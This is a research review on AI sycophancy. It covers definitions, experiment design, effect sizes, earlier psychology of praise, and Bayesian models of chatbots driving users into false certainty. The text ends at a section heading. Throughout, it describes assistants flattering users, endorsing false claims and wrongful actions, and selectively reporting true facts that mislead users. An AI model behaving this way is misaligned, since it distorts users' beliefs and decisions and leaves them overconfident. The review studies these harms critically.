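# Effects of sycophantic AI on users' beliefs, confidence and behaviour

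## What sycophancy is and how its effects on people are measured

In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the situation warrant. These assistants are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. People consult them about money, symptoms, job applications and family quarrels, and ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew a model update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, according to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026).

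Someone who hears mostly agreement from an AI assistant may become more confident in mistaken beliefs, make worse decisions, or treat other people worse. People also tend to enjoy agreement, so the assistant they rate highest may not be the one that helps them most.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that an assistant is agreeable because of how developers build and train it, not because it wants something, as a human flatterer usually does. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, name one partial cause as training that rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. *PARROT* (2025), which reviews earlier work, reports that the scoring models developers train on people's choices between answers give extra weight to answers that match the user's beliefs.

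### Three forms, and what does not count

Suppose a user writes that they skipped a close friend's wedding for a weekend trip, told the friend the day before, and now wonder whether that was fair. At least the couple saved some money, they add, because caterers only ever charge for guests who turn up. (Many caterers charge for a headcount that the couple confirms in advance.)

A single sycophantic reply might agree with a user's false claim ("True, they won't have paid for your meal"), endorse the user's action ("You needed that trip, and going was fair") and praise the user ("It shows real maturity that you're even asking").

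Agreement with a false claim is the easiest form of sycophancy to study because someone can look up the correct answer. There is no such answer to whether it was fair to skip a wedding. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term social sycophancy for cases like this, in which the assistant affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than agreeing with a factual claim. Social sycophancy can even involve disagreeing with the user. If a user says, "I think I did something wrong", and the assistant replies that they didn't, it has contradicted their stated belief and still told them what they hoped to hear.

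Praise and agreement can also occur without each other. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A model can agree that the answer is 5 without complimenting the user, or call the user fantastic while giving the correct answer, 6. Most of the excessive praise reported in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) was for what users had produced rather than for the users themselves.

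Warmth is not a fault in itself. If the user had missed the wedding because they were in hospital, "you did nothing unfair" would be true. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if three conditions hold. The user must give a cue, such as an opinion, a hope or a flattering self-description. The reply must move towards that cue. And the move must make the reply less accurate, weaken its scrutiny of the user's premises, or lead it to omit correction the user needed or alternatives they ought to have heard. Politeness, empathy and genuine agreement are not sycophancy because they fail the last condition.

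That last condition is the hard one to apply because it requires judging what a good reply would have been. Experimenters mostly work around it. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy for its experiments as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, whatever they are. An assistant instructed to do this also affirms people who are in the right, so researchers choose subjects on which affirmation is mostly unwarranted. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote discussion topics about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Cheng and colleagues took written dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle with a known solution. Researchers lack this control when participants bring their own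 quarrels, because nobody in the study knows who was right.

### How an experiment runs

Researchers usually recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Sessions can be short. In Batista and Griffiths's study, the median participant took 5.4 minutes, and everyone who finished received $1.10. Participants first answer some questions or describe a situation. Survey software then randomly assigns each of them to a condition. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in which assistant they use, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the assistant.

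A system prompt, an instruction that the participant does not see, determines how the assistant responds. In the sycophantic condition it tells the model to affirm the user, and the wedding guest would get something like the reply above. In the neutral condition the assistant gives several perspectives and neither affirms nor disputes the user's view. It might observe that the trip was important to the user, that the friend had little time to absorb the news, and that people differ on what a close friendship demands. In the challenging condition the assistant questions or disputes the user's view. It might ask why the user waited until the day before, and what they would have thought if their friend had done this to them. An assistant with this instruction will also find fault with a user who behaved well, so a challenging reply is not necessarily an honest one.

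Ibrahim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout, with identical instructions on tone and format. Because such models tend to affirm users by default, the model first wrote each neutral reply, and a second pass then removed any remaining validating language. For the challenging condition, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

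The participant then chats with the assistant. In the live study by Cheng and colleagues, people recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it over eight rounds. After the chat, participants give ratings, usually on scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and studies often check that the assistant behaved as intended. Rehani and colleagues built a questionnaire suited to this check from 877 people's ratings of written conversations. Its eight items fall into three groups: uncritical agreement (whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions), obsequiousness (whether it flattered excessively) and excitement (whether it seemed enthusiastic).

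### Compared with what?

Studies measure the effect of sycophancy by comparing a sycophantic condition with another condition, but they differ in which one they choose. Besides the neutral and challenging conditions, the comparison can be a default condition or a no-AI control. In the default condition, an off-the-shelf model gets no instruction about agreeing or disagreeing. In a no-AI control, participants do the same task or surveys without talking to an assistant about it.

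In a hypothetical study, the participants have all let a friend down, like the wedding guest. The study measures perceived rightness, which is a participant's rating of how right their own behaviour in a conflict was.

| Condition | Average perceived rightness, 1 to 7 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.2 |
| Default | 5.0 |
| No-AI control | 4.7 |
| Neutral | 4.6 |
| Challenging | 3.9 |

A researcher who ran only the sycophantic and challenging conditions would report a gap of 1.3 points, but 0.8 points of it come from the challenging assistant pulling people below the level they would have reached with no assistant. The comparison would show that an assistant's manner matters, but not which of the two assistants caused the change. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection to the conflict experiments of Cheng and colleagues. At least in the study with written scenarios, the "non-sycophantic"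 assistant in those experiments sided with the crowd's verdict that the user was wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues chose the neutral condition as their main comparison because it separates the effect of affirmation from the effect of not being challenged. The difference here is 0.6 points. This comparison is less informative about ordinary use, because few people talk to an assistant whose validating language has been removed by researchers.

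The 0.2-point gap between the sycophantic and default conditions estimates the effect of making products more sycophantic than they are now. A small gap may mean that extra affirmation does little, or that the default model already provides most of it. The second explanation is plausible because Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the commercial models in one comparison endorsed users 49% more often than people did.

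Measuring how today's assistants affect their users requires comparing the default condition with the no-AI control (0.3 points). What the control group does also matters. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, one group only filled in surveys at the start and end. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied political opinions. Its first experiment is described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Participants discussed gun control with an unprompted, a validating or a challenging chatbot, while a control group chatted with a bot about owning cats and dogs. Unlike a survey-only control, this holds constant the experience of talking to a machine for a few minutes.

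### What researchers measure

Researchers usually measure beliefs by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement before and after the chat. On contested issues, the average rating can hide changes in opinion. If one person moves from 2 to 1 on a seven-point scale and another moves from 6 to 7, the average stays at 4 even though both opinions have become more extreme. Researchers therefore also compute attitude extremity, the distance between a person's rating and the midpoint of the scale. In this example, it rises from 2 to 3 for both people.

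Batista and Griffiths measured both how confident people were and whether they were right. Participants guessed the rule behind a series of numbers and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The two measures need to be read together, since growing confidence is welcome in someone who is getting closer to the truth. The important measure is therefore calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten answers and gets eight right is well calibrated. If a chat raises their confidence to 95% and they still get eight right, it has made them overconfident. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) combines confidence and accuracy into one number, which is positive for confidence in a correct belief and negative for confidence in a wrong one.

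Studies also measure intentions, especially repair intention, which is a participant's stated willingness to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour after a conflict. Participants can say they would apologise without having to do so, so intentions are weaker evidence than conduct. Conduct is harder to observe in an online study, but Conlon and Schwardmann come closer by having participants make decisions with money at stake, such as how to invest or how much to give away.

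For the remaining measures, participants say whether they trust the assistant ("I can trust B" is one item that Rehani and colleagues used), how good its answers were and whether they would use it again. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also rated it for respect and satisfaction. Researchers can measure willingness to use the assistant again with a rating, as Cheng and colleagues did, or with a choice. Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three unlabelled assistants and pick one to continue with, while Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants about using the same chatbot again, and their answers could affect what they got in a later task. All of these measure approval, so researchers need the other measures to tell whether the assistant served the person.

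### Reading the numbers

A gap of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale is hard to compare with a gap on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers usually solve this by reporting an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the standard deviation in the invented study is 1.5, the effect size for the sycophantic condition compared with the neutral one is 0.6 / 1.5, or d = 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and recommends a more intuitive interpretation, the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. For d = 0.4 that chance is about 61%, where 50% would mean no difference.

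Effect sizes vary a good deal even within one paper. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one and found d = 0.73 for how much validation and recognition people felt it gave them, but d = 0.18 for how much effort they then expected to need to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. Small effects can matter, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they add up across hundreds of millions of users. That argument depends on the effects lasting beyond the survey, which a single session cannot establish.

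Any such figure is an estimate from a sample. With 200 people in each group, the invented d of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. With only 50 in each group, the interval would run from just above zero to 0.8. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*). When an interval includes zero, researchers say that the difference is not statistically significant, but if the interval is wide, the effect could still be sizeable. Researchers can argue that an effect is negligible only if the whole interval lies close to zero.

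A statistically significant result is also weaker evidence if researchers measure many outcomes and report only the significant ones. In a study with 20 unrelated outcomes and no real effects, the chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% threshold is about 64%. Preregistration helps prevent this selective reporting. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers specify their design and analysis and post the plan where others can find it before they see any results, then report every analysis they planned. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see where. For instance, Batista and Griffiths disclose that they preregistered one language model to mark participants' guesses as right or wrong but used a cheaper one.

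## What psychology had found about praise and agreement before chatbots

Psychologists studied agreement and praise decades before language models existed. In their studies, it came from articles, strangers, spouses, advertisements and, in one experiment, a 1990s computer. The results suggest several ways an agreeable assistant might affect its users, some of them contradictory.

### Choosing information that agrees

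Selective exposure is people's tendency to seek out information that supports what they already think and avoid information that challenges it. In a typical experiment, participants state an opinion or make a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then choose what to read from a list of article titles, usually half supporting their position and half opposing it. In one of the earliest studies (Adams, 1961), mothers said whether genes or environment mattered more to a child's development, then chose between speeches defending each view. Most chose the speech that defended their own view.

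The meta-analysis *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled the results of 91 studies of people's preference for information that agrees with them, with just under 8,000 participants. The average preference was d = 0.36. If people had to choose between one article on each side, an effect of that size would mean about 66% chose the one that agreed with them. The preference was stronger on issues that touch people's lasting values, such as abortion (d = 0.51), than on other issues (d = 0.24). It disappeared when the articles came from people with no expertise.

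Hart and colleagues explain the pattern with two motives, a wish to defend one's views and a wish to be accurate. The wish to be accurate can be stronger, for example when people expect to debate an issue and can use the other side's arguments. When disagreeing information was more useful for the task at hand, the preference for agreeing information reversed (d = −0.39). Only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis were in this situation, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

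If the same holds for AI, most people who can choose between an agreeable assistant and a critical one will choose the agreeable one, but a large minority will not. Someone rehearsing for a hostile meeting, for example, may well want the critic. The parallel is imperfect because participants in these studies could usually see which side an article was on, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question gets one answer and doesn't see the others it could have given. This is closer to what Freedman and Sears, in a 1965 review of the field, called de facto selective exposure, in which people mostly encounter information they agree with because their surroundings are full of it, whether or not they looked for it. An assistant could likewise expose users mostly to agreement even if they would have been happy to hear both sides.

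Selective exposure also differs from positive testing, the habit of checking a guess only against cases that should fit it. People show this habit in Wason's number task, and Batista and Griffiths gave their participants a version of that task.

### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

Loewenstein and Molnar (2018) describe economic work on belief-based utility, the idea that people gain or lose from a belief itself as well as from the choices it informs. Someone who thinks they are a good parent, for example, enjoys thinking so even when no decision depends on it. Standard economic models leave out the wish to feel validated because they assume a belief is worth having only if it helps a person choose well.

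Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job to open a bakery. They would gain 100 if it succeeded and lose 60 if it failed, and the true chance of success is 30%, so on average the move would lose them 12 (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60). An assistant praises the plan until the user puts the chance at 50%. They now expect an average gain of 20, so they quit their job. In a standard model, the praise has left them 12 worse off on average. If believing in the bakery also gives them pleasure worth 5, the loss falls to 7, and if the pleasure is worth 15, they come out 3 ahead. If they could never have afforded a bakery, they keep the pleasure and lose nothing.

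A high rating for a flattering assistant may therefore reflect a real benefit to the user, although the user gives it before finding out about any harm the belief causes. Belief-based utility also predicts that people will want agreement less when being wrong could harm their finances or health. Selective exposure research offers little support for this prediction. Hart and colleagues found that people preferred information that agreed with their views about as strongly when the issue had consequences for them (d = 0.39) as when it did not (d = 0.35).

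The idea is also hard to test. Unless researchers separately measure how much pleasure a belief gives the user, they can explain any choice of a flattering assistant by assuming that the user enjoyed the belief enough to make the choice worthwhile.

### Whether everyone likes praise

According to self-enhancement theory, people want to think well of themselves and therefore prefer praise to criticism, whatever their current opinion of themselves. According to psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves. A stable self-view helps them predict how others will treat them, so praise that contradicts it is unsettling. Both theories predict that people with high self-regard will like praise, but only self-enhancement theory predicts the same for people with low self-regard.

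Ashokkumar and Swann (2020), in *The Saboteur Within*, describe a 1992 experiment on this disagreement. People with positive and negative views of themselves chose between meeting an evaluator who had judged them favourably and one who had judged them unfavourably, thinking aloud into a tape recorder as they decided. Those with negative self-views tended to pick the unfavourable evaluator, but the recordings show that the praise attracted them at first. One participant liked the sound of the favourable evaluation, then doubted that it was correct and remarked that the critic "seems to know more about me". Swann (1997) counts more than a dozen replications in different laboratories. According to *The self and identity negotiation* (2016), people with low self-esteem felt torn about unfavourable evaluations and did not savour them, so the choice was not masochistic.

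In follow-up experiments, when participants had to choose quickly or while rehearsing a phone number, even those with negative self-views picked the evaluator who praised them. Ashokkumar and Swann conclude that liking praise is almost automatic, but comparing it with one's self-view takes time and attention.

In two studies of couples, spouses with negative self-views were less committed to partners who thought well of them. These are correlations, so other differences between the couples could explain them. People who were dating preferred partners who thought well of them, even if their own self-views were negative. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, attribute such differences to the risk of rejection, because a critical boyfriend or girlfriend might leave. Their meta-analysis found that the desire for praise and the desire to have one's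 self-view confirmed are both influential, but affect different kinds of response. Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, had proposed such a division, in which feelings about feedback depend on how positive it is and judgements of its accuracy depend on how well it fits the person's self-view. Swann originated the theory that people seek to confirm their self-views, and he also wrote or co-wrote the reviews that support it.

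Self-enhancement theory predicts that praise from an AI assistant will raise every user's ratings of it. Self-verification theory predicts that praise will raise ratings less, or even lower them, among users who think badly of themselves. Both can be partly right, since users with low self-regard might like praise, but less than others do. To test this, researchers have to measure self-regard before the chat, and Kwang and Swann excluded studies that had not measured how participants saw themselves.

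If feelings and judgements divide as Swann and colleagues proposed, nearly all users will favour a flattering assistant when asked whether they enjoyed the conversation, but only some will when asked whether it was right about them. Users also run little risk of being rejected by a chatbot, so those with low self-regard should have less reason to put up with praise they do not believe than someone who is dating and fears rejection.

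Praise and agreement can conflict for users who think poorly of themselves. If someone writes "I always let people down", an assistant that agrees confirms their self-view, while one that praises their loyalty contradicts it. Both replies could be sycophantic, but self-verification theory predicts that the user will trust only the first. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that human helpers acknowledge that the person may have the faults they describe and also point out their good qualities. Praise seems to have limits even for people who think well of themselves. Kwang and Swann cite a study in which such people were less intimate with spouses whose opinion of them was extremely positive.

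### Flattery from a computer, and flattery people see through

All of these findings concern people's reactions to other people or to printed material. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether praise also works when it comes from a machine. They had 41 people do a cooperative task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Participants in the flattery group knew the praise was unrelated to their performance. Compared with people who got generic feedback, they still reported better moods and gave higher ratings to their own performance, the interaction and the computer. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

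The experiment had only about 14 people in each group. That was enough to detect a big benefit of flattery over generic feedback, but far too few to establish that flattery and sincere praise work equally well. If the main result holds for modern assistants, users will enjoy praise from a chatbot even when they know it praises everyone.

Chan and Sengupta (2010) studied flattery with an obvious motive. Participants read a leaflet from a fictional department store that complimented their sense of style. They overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery meant to sell clothes, according to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*. Chan and Sengupta tested whether the compliments would still affect participants' implicit attitudes, which are quick, automatic reactions, unlike the explicit attitudes people reach by thinking a matter over.

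HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Chan and Sengupta did the research, summarises three of the experiments. In the first, participants who had five seconds to answer each question about the store rated its leaflet and sincerity far more favourably than those who had as long as they liked. In the second, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. In the third, participants' considered opinion of the store fell after they read about its drawbacks, such as high prices, but their quick reactions stayed positive.

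Treating a five-second answer as evidence of an attitude outside a person's control assumes that hurrying didn't simply make people less careful. The coupon result depends less on that assumption, because it concerns a choice with no reported time limit. But one of the experiments had only 55 participants, according to HKUST, and reading a leaflet is a much more limited experience than having a conversation.

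The experiments suggest that spotting an AI's flattery may not protect users from it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw on these experiments in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* to argue that warnings might do little.

Swann's work and Chan and Sengupta's both find that people like praise at first and become wary of it when they think about it, but they differ on what happens next. In Swann's account, the wariness outweighs the liking if people have time to think, and it affects whom they choose to interact with and how committed they are to a spouse. In Chan and Sengupta's account, the wariness fades within days and the liking remains. A chatbot user who is wary of a compliment might therefore trust the assistant either less or more a few days later.

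In a study of flattery, Chan and Sengupta asked some participants to write about something they would like to change in themselves, and others to write about a trait they valued. Self-criticism strengthened the effect of flattery on implicit attitudes, and self-affirmation weakened it. This looks like the opposite of what Swann found, but self-verification theory is about people's settled opinions of themselves, not the effects of a few minutes of self-criticism.

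### Whether validation opens people up or closes them

Perceived responsiveness is the sense that another person understands, validates and cares about you. *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Promotes Intellectual Humility* (Reis et al., 2018) found that it makes people more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to accept that their beliefs could be mistaken. A plausible reason is that people who feel secure have less need to defend themselves. On this view, validation from an assistant should make a user more willing to consider that they were wrong.

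Research on confirmation suggests the opposite. In the studies that varied how committed people were to a view, Hart and colleagues found a preference for information that agreed with it of d = 0.43 among the most committed and 0.15 among the least committed. People counted as highly committed if, for instance, they had justified their view to an audience. A user who explains to an assistant why they skipped a friend's wedding, and gets back more reasons why it was fine, is doing something similar and should come away less interested in the friend's side.

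But the same meta-analysis contains some support for the humility prediction. In Frey's 1981 experiment about the store manager's contract, participants who had first read only material supporting their decision showed no preference for more of it, while those who had read only opposing material preferred supporting articles by about half a standard deviation. Across all the studies, the preference for supporting material was 0.16 among people who had just received support and 0.38 among those who had received neither support nor challenge. However, this difference disappeared when Hart and colleagues looked only at studies in which researchers had varied support and challenge, which allow a fairer comparison. Confidence had a more consistent effect. In studies that varied it, the preference was 0.19 among confident people and 0.53 among unconfident ones. An assistant that makes users surer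 of themselves could therefore leave them less inclined to avoid opposing views, even if they are surer of something false.

Part of the conflict may come from treating understanding and agreement as the same thing. A friend can tell the wedding guest, "I see why you needed that trip, and I'd have been hurt too if I were the one getting married." The guest feels understood without being told they were right. A sycophantic assistant offers both understanding and agreement. If humility depends on feeling understood but is undermined by being told you are right, the net effect could go either way. Ibrahim and colleagues measured intellectual humility in their three-week study, which allows a direct test with AI.

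## Mathematical models of a user who talks to an agreeable assistant

Two groups of researchers published mathematical models in 2026 in which an agreeable assistant misleads a user who cares only about the truth and reasons without error. This happens mainly because the user is mistaken about how the assistant chooses what to report. Unlike people in the psychology experiments, the user doesn't like praise or prefer to read what supports them.

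Both models use Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person changes their mind. Suppose someone who wants to open a bakery starts out 50% sure that their town can support one, which is odds of 1 to 1. Any one fact about local trade is encouraging with probability 0.6 if the town can support a bakery and 0.4 if it can't. Each encouraging fact multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each discouraging fact divides them by 1.5. One encouraging fact takes the person to 60%, and two take them to 69%. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses this rule as the benchmark for rational belief change, and notes that independent pieces of evidence should lead to the same belief whether they arrive one by one or together. But 1.5 is the right multiplier only if nobody has filtered the facts. An encouraging fact should count for less when it comes from a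 friend who never mentions discouraging ones.

### Examples drawn from the user's own idea

Batista and Griffiths model a user who assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about how something works, and an assistant that supplies examples. The user tells the assistant one hypothesis, and is more likely to choose one they think is probable. An unbiased assistant would ignore this and draw an example from the real world, but the sycophantic assistant draws one from the world as it would be if the stated hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this, and updates their probabilities as if the example were independent evidence.

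Write p(h) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) for the probability of seeing example d if h is true. After seeing d, the user's new belief in h is

p(d|h) × p(h) / p(d)

where p(d) is how likely the user thought example d was. To get p(d), the user multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of d under that hypothesis, and adds up the results.

Among many users with the same starting beliefs, a share p(h) state hypothesis h, and the assistant gives example d to a fraction p(d|h) of those. Adding these shares up over all hypotheses gives the total share of users who receive d. This equals p(d), so each example turns up exactly as often as the users expected. The average new belief in h is the sum, over all examples, of the new belief after each example multiplied by how often that example turns up. The p(d) terms cancel, which leaves p(h) multiplied by the sum of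 p(d|h) over all examples. That sum is 1, so the average new belief is p(h), the same as the old one.

In the bakery case, suppose the town can't support a bakery but every user is 70% sure that it can, so 70% of them state the false view and 30% the true one. An encouraging example is shown to 54% of users (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), and their confidence in the false view rises to 78%. The other 46% see a discouraging example, and their confidence falls to 61%. Average confidence stays at 70%. An unbiased assistant would have given encouraging examples to only 40% of users, and average confidence would have dropped to 68% after one example and kept falling with more.

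Individual users do not stay at 70%, however. Batista and Griffiths show this by considering a user who receives a series of examples, all drawn from the same stated hypothesis. This assumes that the user keeps the same hypothesis, whereas the calculation of the average lets them choose again each round. The examples look just as they would if the hypothesis were true, so the user grows steadily surer of it. If someone keeps telling the assistant that the town can support a bakery, 50 examples would typically include 30 encouraging ones and 20 discouraging ones, which would raise their confidence from 70% to just over 99%.

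The group result is the same if users instead restate their view each round according to what they now believe, because any given sequence of examples is exactly as likely across the whole group as before. Each user still drifts towards certainty, though possibly of a different view from the one they first stated. Either way, almost all users end up sure, about 70% that the town can support a bakery and 30% that it can't, while the average belief stays the same.

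*First Impressions Matter*, an earlier economics paper by Rabin and Schrag (1999), models how people can become nearly certain of something false by misreading new information as supporting what they already think. The user in Batista and Griffiths's model, by contrast, reads each example correctly and is wrong only about where it came from. Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on people, using the number task.

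### A conversation in rounds

The assistant in that model is only mildly sycophantic. It doesn't search for the most flattering example, and in the bakery case 40% of what it tells a user who holds the false view is evidence against that view. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that does search for it. The researchers wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots.

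Their model concerns a question with two possible answers, H = 1, which is true, and H = 0, which is false. For the bakery, H = 0 is the view that the town can support one. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who is 70% sure of the false answer voices it 70% of the time.
2. The assistant privately collects two facts that bear on the question.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π, it makes whichever claim will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they just voiced, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
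4. The user updates by Bayes' rule and takes the new belief into the next round.

The sycophancy rate, π, ranges from 0, where the assistant is always impartial, to 1, where it is always sycophantic. The assistant never aims to persuade the user of either answer. A feedback loop still arises because the user's new belief affects which opinion they voice next, and that opinion affects the assistant's reply.

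Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false answer grows. They call the spiral catastrophic if that confidence reaches 99% at any point, which stands for the level at which someone might act dangerously on the belief. Simulated users started with 50% confidence in the false answer, and each fact pointed the wrong way with probability 0.4. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

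The first model is of a naive user, who assumes that the assistant is impartial. Catastrophic spirals were very rare when π was 0 (no sycophancy) and significantly more common when it was 0.1. When π was 1 (full sycophancy), they happened to half of all users, because the assistant's reports no longer depended on the truth and the answer each user ended up believing was a matter of chance.

To test whether false claims alone could have produced this result, Chandra and colleagues simulated an assistant that made random claims with probability π, regardless of what the user had said. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic assistant did at every value of π above 0.

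### Misleading someone with true facts

Forbidding the assistant to lie made catastrophic spirals less common, but their rate still rose with π. In the model, an assistant can therefore cause these spirals while stating only true facts.

An impartial assistant reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. Suppose instead that the assistant is always sycophantic but always truthful. If the user has just voiced the false view, the assistant reports a misleading fact unless both of its facts point to the truth. Both do 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so the user hears a misleading fact the other 64% of the time. If the user has just voiced the true view, the assistant reports a misleading fact only when both of its facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

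Each misleading fact multiplies the odds of the false view by 1.5, and each accurate one divides them by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds and has heard 11 more misleading facts than accurate ones is 98.9% sure of the false view, and a twelfth takes them past 99%. With an impartial assistant, the chance of the user ever passing 99% is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

At the start, the selective assistant is no more misleading than the impartial one. A user who is 50% confident in each view voices each half the time, so the selective assistant also reports misleading facts 40% of the time, the average of 64% when the user voices the false view and 16% when they voice the true one. But if the first three facts happen to be misleading, the user's confidence in the false view rises to 77%, and they voice it so often that the next fact has a 53% chance of misleading them. Above 71% confidence, the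 user's error tends to grow instead of correcting itself. If the conversation could go on indefinitely, about 15% of naive users would reach 99% certainty of the false view, roughly 20 times as many as with an impartial assistant. The rest would come to believe the truth.

There is no such tipping point if π is low. When a truthful assistant is sycophantic less than about 42% of the time, even a user who is certain of the false view hears more accurate facts than misleading ones. Sycophancy still makes spirals more likely, but further conversation tends to undo them. For an assistant that may lie, the threshold is about 17%.

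Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70% for leading models, citing tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025). Batista and Griffiths report that in those tests, which used medical and mathematical questions, the models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Both thresholds lie between these two figures. Neither figure really measures π, because the tests looked at how models respond when a user disagrees with them, not at which facts they mention.

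### A user who knows the assistant may be sycophantic

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies but not how often it chooses them that way (π). The user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then learns about both π and the question as the conversation goes on.

A user who knows the assistant's strategy should weigh its replies differently. Suppose a user says the town can support a bakery, and knows that the assistant is truthful but always selective. An encouraging fact should then multiply the odds by 1.31 instead of 1.5, because the assistant would probably have found one to report whether or not the town could support a bakery. A discouraging fact should divide the odds by 2.25, because the assistant reports one only when it has no encouraging fact to report. If the assistant may lie and is always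 sycophantic, its agreement should not change the odds.

The table summarises the simulations for both kinds of user.

| User | Sycophantic replies | Rate of catastrophic spirals as π rises | Where the rate is significantly above the rate at π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | May be false | Rises to 50% | 0.1 and above |
| Naive | True but selected | Rises, but stays lower | 0.1 and above |
| Informed | May be false | Rises, then declines from about 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
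| Informed | True but selected | Rises | 0.2 and above |

Informed users had far fewer catastrophic spirals than naive ones. A very sycophantic assistant that can lie agrees with everything, so informed users notice, stop believing it and stay close to 50% confidence, without learning the truth or being deluded. A truthful sycophant is harder to spot because it sometimes has to contradict the user, and it caused more spirals among informed users than the assistant that could lie.

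A user can understand the assistant's strategy and still be worse off because of it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if the chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run and must report the outcome honestly. To get the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. If the investigation had fully revealed who was guilty, the judge would have convicted 30.

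The judge's beliefs are right on average, since assigning a 50% chance of guilt to 60% of defendants and zero to the other 40% gives an average of 30%. Bayes' rule guarantees that average, but it does not determine how often a belief crosses the threshold for action. Likewise, an informed user's beliefs are right on average, but Bayes' rule does not determine how often they cross the 99% threshold. However, the prosecutor wants a particular verdict and commits to a method that the judge can see, whereas the assistant has no preferred answer and the user has to guess how sycophantic it is.

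Bayes' rule also limits how far an assistant can mislead a user who understands how it behaves. When such a user first becomes 99% sure of an answer, there is at most a 1% chance that they are wrong. If they started at even odds, their risk of a catastrophic spiral is therefore at most about 1%, averaged over all the sycophancy rates they thought possible. This limit does not apply to the naive user, whose picture of the assistant is false. The paper's title refers to "ideal Bayesians", but the large effects it reports come from ideal reasoning on a mistaken premise. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increase in risk for informed users can be small, but argue that even a very slight increase is dangerous when so many people use chatbots. Their result is one reason to doubt that warnings are a complete solution. Other researchers have tested this question on people.

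### How much depends on the assumptions

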